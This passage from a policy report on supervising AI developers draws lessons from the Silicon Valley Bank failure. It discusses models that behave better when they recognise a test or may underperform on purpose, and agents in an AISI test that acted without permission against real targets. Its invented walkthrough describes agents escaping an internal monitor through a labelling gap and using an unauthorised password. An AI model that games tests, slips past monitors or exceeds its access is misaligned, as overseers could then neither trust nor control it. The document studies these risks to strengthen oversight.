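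Examiners can compare runs in which the model says it is being tested with runs in which it does not. Suppose it says so in 20% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 6% of the others. The overall rate is 5%, but 6% is probably a better guide to real use. Even 6% could be too low if the model sometimes recognised the test without saying so. A fairer comparison uses two versions of each scenario that differ only in the clues that it is a test, for example a made-up company name in one and a plausible name in the other.

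Test results can also depend on when in training the model is tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study of the open model OLMo-3 in which the model's stated awareness of being tested rose, fell and rose again over successive stages of training. Examiners who saw only one version could mistake a temporary dip for an improvement, so they should ask for several versions.

### Three partial answers

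One response is to make tests look like ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to engage with the work. The result is therefore weak evidence of what those two would have done in the tasks they refused.

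Realistic tests can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. A sealed imitation of the internet would have been safer, but a capable model might have recognised it as fake.

Access to a model's internals lets examiners look for signs that it knows it is being tested, even if it does not say so. They could search its activations for patterns that appear when it recognises a test, suppress those patterns, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Worse behaviour would be a strong reason to distrust the original result. No change would be weaker evidence in the result's favour, because the examiners might have found the wrong pattern, and AISI's experience with probes shows how easily irrelevant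 habits can distort the findings of such methods.

Records of real use can show how a model behaves in everyday conditions, without artificial scenarios, and examiners can use them for backtesting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that reviewers confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. But a new model has no such records before its developer starts using it, and a model may behave well for months only because it has had no opportunity to do something terrible.

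### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose examiners have dealt with all these problems and run 300 independent trials without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If a test produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of trials. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

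| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound | Expected failures in a million uses at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 clean trials cannot rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 failures over a million uses. That might be tolerable if each failure is a spelling mistake, but not if it is an agent deleting a customer's records. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

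The same arithmetic applies to dangerous skills. If a model fails a hacking task thirty times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker would need ten or eleven attempts on average to succeed.

Related trials provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios that examiners ran ten times each. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

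*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *r* measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. If *r* is 1, they are worth only 30, and the bound is 9.5%. Examiners with a limited budget therefore learn more from new scenarios than from repeats of old ones.

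The calculation is even less reliable when there is an adversary, because it assumes that the requests in the test resemble those in use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of a kind that always gets past a safeguard. A random sample of 300 would miss that kind 97% of the time, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly and tell others. When a safeguard faces attackers, examiners should also report how hard skilled people tried to break it, for instance that four specialists failed in 60 hours.

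### Wording a conclusion and setting its expiry date

No test described here can show that a model is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was not mature enough for independent tests to certify that a system is safe, and the problems with elicitation and evaluation awareness still support that caution. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators' public reports explain the scope of the work, the supporting evidence, the main limitations and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on.

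A conclusion about hacking skill could sensibly expire after three months, which would fit the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose. It should expire sooner if the model, its tools or its safeguards change.

For an invented model called M-4, tested on the hospital scenario, the supervisor could write:

> M-4 solved 54 of 200 private hacking tasks, or 27%, with a 95% range of 21–33%. This is below the danger mark of 35%. Examiners had a helpful-only version, with filters off, for 20 business days. They allowed ten attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the score stopped rising at 30 million tokens. In 4% of attempts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. Examiners did not retrain it, so they cannot rule out deliberate underperformance. They also did not test several agents working together, or the version the developer's own staff use. This conclusion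 applies to M-4 with its present tools until 28 February 2027. It ends earlier if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, or if anyone finds a method that gets a markedly higher score.

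## Turning findings into corrections

Examiners who have reached a sound conclusion still have to get the company to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had yet to fix 31 faults that its supervisors had reported to it in writing. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office), puts the estimated cost to the fund that insures American deposits at $20 billion.

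### From a draft finding to an order

An American bank examiner who finds a fault normally discusses a draft of the finding with the bank's managers, who can correct factual errors and explain how they would fix the fault. The agency then sends the bank a formal finding. The Federal Reserve issues these in two grades, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention", and sets a date for the bank's answer. In May 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had 90 days to answer three urgent findings, and its answer had to include a search for related faults that the examiners had missed.

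A finding carries no immediate penalty, as Tarullo points out. Examiners later test the bank's fix and close the finding if it works. If the fault remains, they can lower the bank's rating or begin enforcement. Enforcement often starts with a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement about what the bank will do. Binding orders and fines come after that.

Examiners give each bank six marks, known as CAMELS: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A 2 means satisfactory and a 3 means less than satisfactory. One grave weakness can outweigh several good marks because the overall mark is not an average. Holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets get separate ratings for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. From best to worst, the ratings are "Broadly Meets Expectations", "Conditionally Meets Expectations",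 "Deficient-1" and "Deficient-2". According to the Federal Reserve, a Deficient-1 in any of the three areas creates a presumption that supervisors will take informal enforcement action.

Regulators began loosening this system in 2025. In October, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal ground for a cease-and-desist order. The new definition would generally cover only practices likely to materially harm a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve did not join the proposal but has aligned its supervision with the same standard. Under a November 2025 Federal Reserve rule, a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve also began requiring specific approval before examiners could run the same examination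 at several banks.

Less than seven months before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had satisfactory ratings for capital and liquidity but a deficient rating for governance. The November 2025 rule would have classified it as well managed.

### Silicon Valley Bank, date by date

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's state regulator supervised it. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of the bank's failure, published in April 2023. Most of the dates below come from that review, including its *Executive Summary*.

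| Date | What supervisors found or did | Rating or delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2020 | They cut scheduled examination hours by more than 40% as the bank grew, and from 2018 reported weak risk management | Satisfactory every year, with liquidity "strong" |
| 5 June 2019 | They issued a finding on the oversight of technology | Still open when the bank failed |
| February 2021 | They moved the bank into the programme for large banks | The new team took over fully only in July |
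| 3 May 2021 | The old team issued its last bank ratings, based on work from autumn 2020 | Satisfactory, with liquidity still "strong" |
| 2 November 2021 | The new team issued six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent | Supervisors considered a downgrade and put it off |
| 31 May 2022 | They issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 90 days to respond |
| July 2022 | The bank failed its own liquidity stress test, which broke a regulation | Supervisors treated the shortfall as "operational" and issued no finding |
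| 17 August 2022 | They lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 and rated governance Deficient-1 | First downgrade since at least 2017; work on a memorandum of understanding followed |
| 15 November 2022 | They issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate models were unreliable | They planned another downgrade but never completed it |
| 1 December 2022 | Examiners warned their superiors that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | Memorandum still in draft |
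| 14 February 2023 | Staff told the Board that the bank had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Memorandum still in draft |
| 10 March 2023 | Regulators closed the bank after a run | Memorandum never delivered; 31 findings open |

The most damaging delay probably began in autumn 2021, when the new team had seen enough to consider rating governance Deficient-1. The old team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, based on a time when the bank was much smaller. The new team and its superiors decided they did not yet have the support to contradict that rating, and staff in Washington granted a six-month waiver so that examiners could gather more evidence. The downgrade came about nine months after the team first discussed it.

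The memorandum then took more than seven months to write. The San Francisco Fed, two groups of staff in Washington and the Californian regulator all had input on the text, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a concern to an enforcement action often weren't clear or specific, which may have added to the delay.

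The bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, including five of the 12 urgent ones. At least 12 findings concerned computer systems and data security, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

### What examiners missed, and what they saw but did not force

Examiners missed how easily the bank could lose its deposits. Tarullo notes that 94% of them were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. Under the standard measure for banks in its size group, most of these deposits counted as stable funding. Examiners also did not regard interest-rate risk as material until late 2022, and they seem to have been reassured that so many of the bank's bonds had government backing. Faster enforcement procedures would not have helped with either mistake, because examiners had no reason to escalate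 risks they thought were small.

The supervisors also saw other faults but did not force the bank to correct them. In several annual examinations they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but raised them only as written advice or spoken remarks. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding on its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. When the bank's models showed too much risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning sign, yet the supervisors took no quick or tough action.

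The bank also had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) says supervisors could have cited this as a violation but did not because the bank was looking for a replacement. The review also says that after the May findings they could have recommended an enforcement action with "compensating controls", temporary limits on a company while it fixes its problems. These might have restricted the bank's risk-taking or brought in an outside reviewer.

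The two kinds of failure were connected. In August 2022 supervisors chose a rating of Deficient-1 instead of Deficient-2, the rating for faults that threaten a firm's safety, because the bank's finances still looked sound. If they had understood the bond losses, they would have seen the governance faults as more urgent.

Timing also affected how much a correction could achieve. In November 2021, before interest rates rose, the bank could probably have sold or hedged its bonds at modest cost. By August 2022 it already had large losses, and a memorandum could not have reversed them.

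### Competing diagnoses

Barr's review puts part of the blame on weaker rules. Congress raised the size threshold for strict regulation in 2018, and the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules the next year. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to act on that shortfall. Its capital would also have been $1.9 billion lower. The review acknowledges, though, that the bank might have limited its growth to stay below the older thresholds. GAO found in a second report, also called *Bank Supervision* (2024), that the Federal Reserve had no enforceable standards for corporate governance and risk management, which may have delayed stronger action.

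The rules explain why the bank escaped some tests, but not why supervisors let 15 findings stay open for more than a year. The review points to a timid culture as the reason. Staff repeatedly told Barr's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general also investigated, and its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), stresses that the inspector general was harder on the staff than Barr had been and did not blame a less assertive culture. Tarullo, however, reads the same document as a sign that the agency's leaders had made enforcement harder to start. Both readings may be right, since a report can describe a high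 threshold for enforcement without identifying who set it.

Banks, and later the Federal Reserve's leaders, argued that examiners paid too much attention to process. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" and that supervisors had lost sight of core financial risks. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in June 2025 that supervisors should give less weight to processes and documentation.

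The subjects of the 31 findings partly support this view, and Tarullo agrees that examiners studied how the bank managed its liquidity more closely than how much it had. But the remedy doesn't fit the case very well. The findings on governance and risk management were among the best early warnings, and supervisors discounted them because the financial results looked good. Examiners who had looked only at financial results would have been even slower to worry.

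Tarullo's own explanation is that attempts to make supervision systematic can discourage judgement. An agency's leaders cannot watch every examiner, so they issue a list of priorities. They add an item for each new worry, and cautious examiners follow the list closely as a checklist. Leaders who want tougher supervision make the list longer, which leaves examiners less time for anything that isn't on it. Examiners may also write up trivial faults in listed areas to show that they are doing their job. A bank can therefore have good reason to complain of overreach while its examiners miss the risk that later causes it to fail.

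Consistent with this account, Barr's review shows that staff in Washington rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022. They praised the Silicon Valley Bank team for concentrating on risk management, the board and internal audit, which were important subjects but not the ones that caused the bank to fail. The public documents contain little of what supervisors told one another, though, so outsiders cannot tell whether an examiner raised the bond losses and was overruled.

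Barr's review acknowledges that a single failure cannot show how much each cause contributed. Telling the causes apart matters to a new supervisor because they need different remedies. Deadlines for decisions would counter timidity but would not reveal an unseen risk. Reserving time for unlisted concerns might reveal such a risk, but without a deadline it could still sit in a draft for seven months.

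### Applying the sequence to AI developers

A finding about an AI developer should go to a named recipient who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest a senior employee with formal responsibility for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person may have reasons to play down bad news, or too little authority to delay a product. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that private evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and as a last resort to the government.

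A public supervisor has no reason to go through those stages in order. It could send every urgent finding to the safety officer and the board on the same day. If an urgent finding is overdue, it should go automatically to the official who can issue a binding order. That official would then have a few days to act or record a reason for waiting. At Silicon Valley Bank, each step up required someone to make a new case and win agreement for it. If the step were automatic, whoever wanted to wait would have to make the case instead. If a fault immediately endangered other companies or national security, the supervisor should tell the responsible agencies at once.

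Not every fault should delay a release. To decide which ones should, the supervisor could ask whether releasing the model would make the harm more likely and whether anyone could undo it. If a filter misses many more dangerous requests than the developer claims, the developer should fix it before releasing the model to the public, or limit access until it is fixed. The developer should strengthen weak protection against theft before storing a more dangerous model on the same computers. An incomplete test record that affects no important conclusion can have a later deadline. The developer should fix faults in internal monitoring before its own staff start using the model.

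Wills would have supervisors begin with informal guidance and escalate only if needed. That is sensible for small matters, but the interest-rate remarks at Silicon Valley Bank show the risk of informality. A spoken remark has no deadline, and the next examiner may never hear of it. Even minor faults should go into a single register, each with an owner and a deadline. GAO recommended that the FDIC adopt a similar centralised system for tracking its recommendations, Banking Dive reports. The lead examiner could keep a long register from becoming a checklist by stating each quarter which three faults matter most and which new worry is missing from it.

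The supervisor should retest important repairs itself, using tests the developer has not seen. A developer's statement that it has fixed a fault is useful evidence, but the people who make that statement may want the model released. Ideally, the retest would include someone who did not write the original finding, since the person who wrote it may look only for the fault as first described.

If the supervisor rates developers, it should rate safeguards, monitoring and governance separately, and each rating should expire when a much more capable model arrives. Otherwise, an outdated "satisfactory" rating could protect a developer, as one protected Silicon Valley Bank.

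### Secrecy, redaction and the right to block a report

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve released many of its letters to the bank, which are normally confidential. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) treats this release as an exception. Tarullo notes that the FDIC did not do the same for the two other banks that failed that spring. The public therefore learns about supervision mostly from its failures and sees almost nothing of the cases in which it worked.

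METR published its work on AI developers in 2026 under several different arrangements.

| Work | What the developer could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, May | Companies could not require approval before publication | METR published, but left out some supporting context without marking each omission |
| Investigation at OpenAI with Redwood Research, August | Redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | The report explained how significant the redactions were |
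| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claim, October | Redact any part or veto publication | Anthropic did neither |
| Study of AI research speed at Anthropic, autumn | Redact sensitive evidence | Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and METR disclosed this |

In some of these cases the developer has not used its right to veto a report, which is encouraging. But an evaluator who knows the company has that right may still soften a sentence to get the rest published, and readers would not know.

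Charnock and colleagues describe a compromise called an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings but still lets the evaluator disclose the purpose and dates of the visit. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, and people would at least notice a missing report. But announcing only the visit may also reassure people who assume it went well. Charnock and colleagues prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block publication, though they could have narrow rights to redact.

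Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that a developer could redact security details, legally privileged material, commercial secrets and other parties' confidential information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The exemption for commercial secrets is the most open to abuse, since almost any serious fault could hurt sales. A supervisor could have an official who is not involved in the examination decide disputed redactions.

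Publication also has drawbacks. Tarullo warns that supervisors who must publish more may put less in writing. Information does not always create pressure to fix a problem, either. Bank analysts knew about Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses, but most large depositors seem not to have worried until the bank announced that it needed capital. Publishing an unrepaired fault in an AI system can also show attackers how to exploit it.

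A supervisor could publish its findings in two stages. Every quarter it would list how many findings each developer had open, how urgent they were and how long they had been open. It would publish the details of each finding once the developer had fixed the problem, or sooner if the details would not help an attacker. If bank supervisors had published such a list in early 2022, it would have shown that Silicon Valley Bank had five urgent findings open, one of them since June 2020.

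### One invented finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose the developer of M-4, the invented model tested on the hospital scenario, is about to let its staff use a stronger successor, M-5. A resident examiner compares one day's computing records with the log of the system that monitors internal agents. The computing records list 12,400 agent sessions, but the log contains only 11,532. The other 868 sessions, or 7%, ran without monitoring, and all of them carried an unusual label. METR found a real fault of this type at Anthropic in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity, and the monitoring system then skipped it.

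| Day | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The examiner finds the missing sessions |
| 2 | Examiners have agents with the unusual label open decoy password files 60 times; the monitor raises no alarm; the developer receives a draft finding |
| 5 | The developer accepts the fault but disputes its severity |
| 7 | The supervisor issues an urgent finding, with a repair due on day 21 |
| 19 | The developer reports a repair |
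| 21 | The retest fails, and the finding becomes overdue |
| 30 | The developer reports a second repair |
| 33 | The second retest succeeds |
| 34 | The supervisor closes the finding |
| 94 | Examiners repeat the test without notice |

The developer's day 5 response shows that 140 of the sessions ran on machines with no network connection. Examiners correct the figure to 728 sessions, or 5.9%, but still rate the finding as urgent. The percentage describes how often agents happened to run without monitoring, but an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring could choose the unusual label every time. Some of these agents can also change the code used to train later models.

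The formal finding goes to the safety officer and the board's safety committee. It imposes two compensating controls until it is closed: agents with the unusual label lose access to the internet and to training code, and staff may not start using M-5. It also states that, to close it, the developer must supply the change to its software, records from seven days on which the two sets match, and a search of the past six months for agents that misused the gap. The search finds three sessions in which an agent used a password that nobody had given it. Examiners open a separate finding about those sessions, so that repairing the monitoring does not close both.

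The developer's records match for seven days, so a supervisor that relied on paperwork would probably have closed the finding on day 19. For the retest, an examiner who did not write the finding tries 300 harmless but forbidden actions, starting agents in many ways. The monitor misses nine, all by agents that a scheduled program had started. The developer had fixed the label but still assumed that a person starts every agent.

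The finding is now overdue, so it goes automatically to the official who can issue orders. That official keeps M-5 out of use, lowers the developer's rating for monitoring and sets day 45 as the date for a binding order to shut down every agent outside the monitor's coverage. In its next quarterly list, the supervisor will report that the developer missed an urgent deadline, without describing how the gap worked.

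The second repair makes the monitor identify agents from the computing records, regardless of how they are labeled. It misses none of a new set of 300 actions, so the true miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence if the trials are independent. Staff start using M-5 on day 34. They could have started 13 days earlier if the first repair had passed. The supervisor then publishes the finding, the developer's objection and the failed retest. If the gap appears again in the unannounced test on day 94, the supervisor reopens the finding as overdue, and the developer does not get another 14 days.
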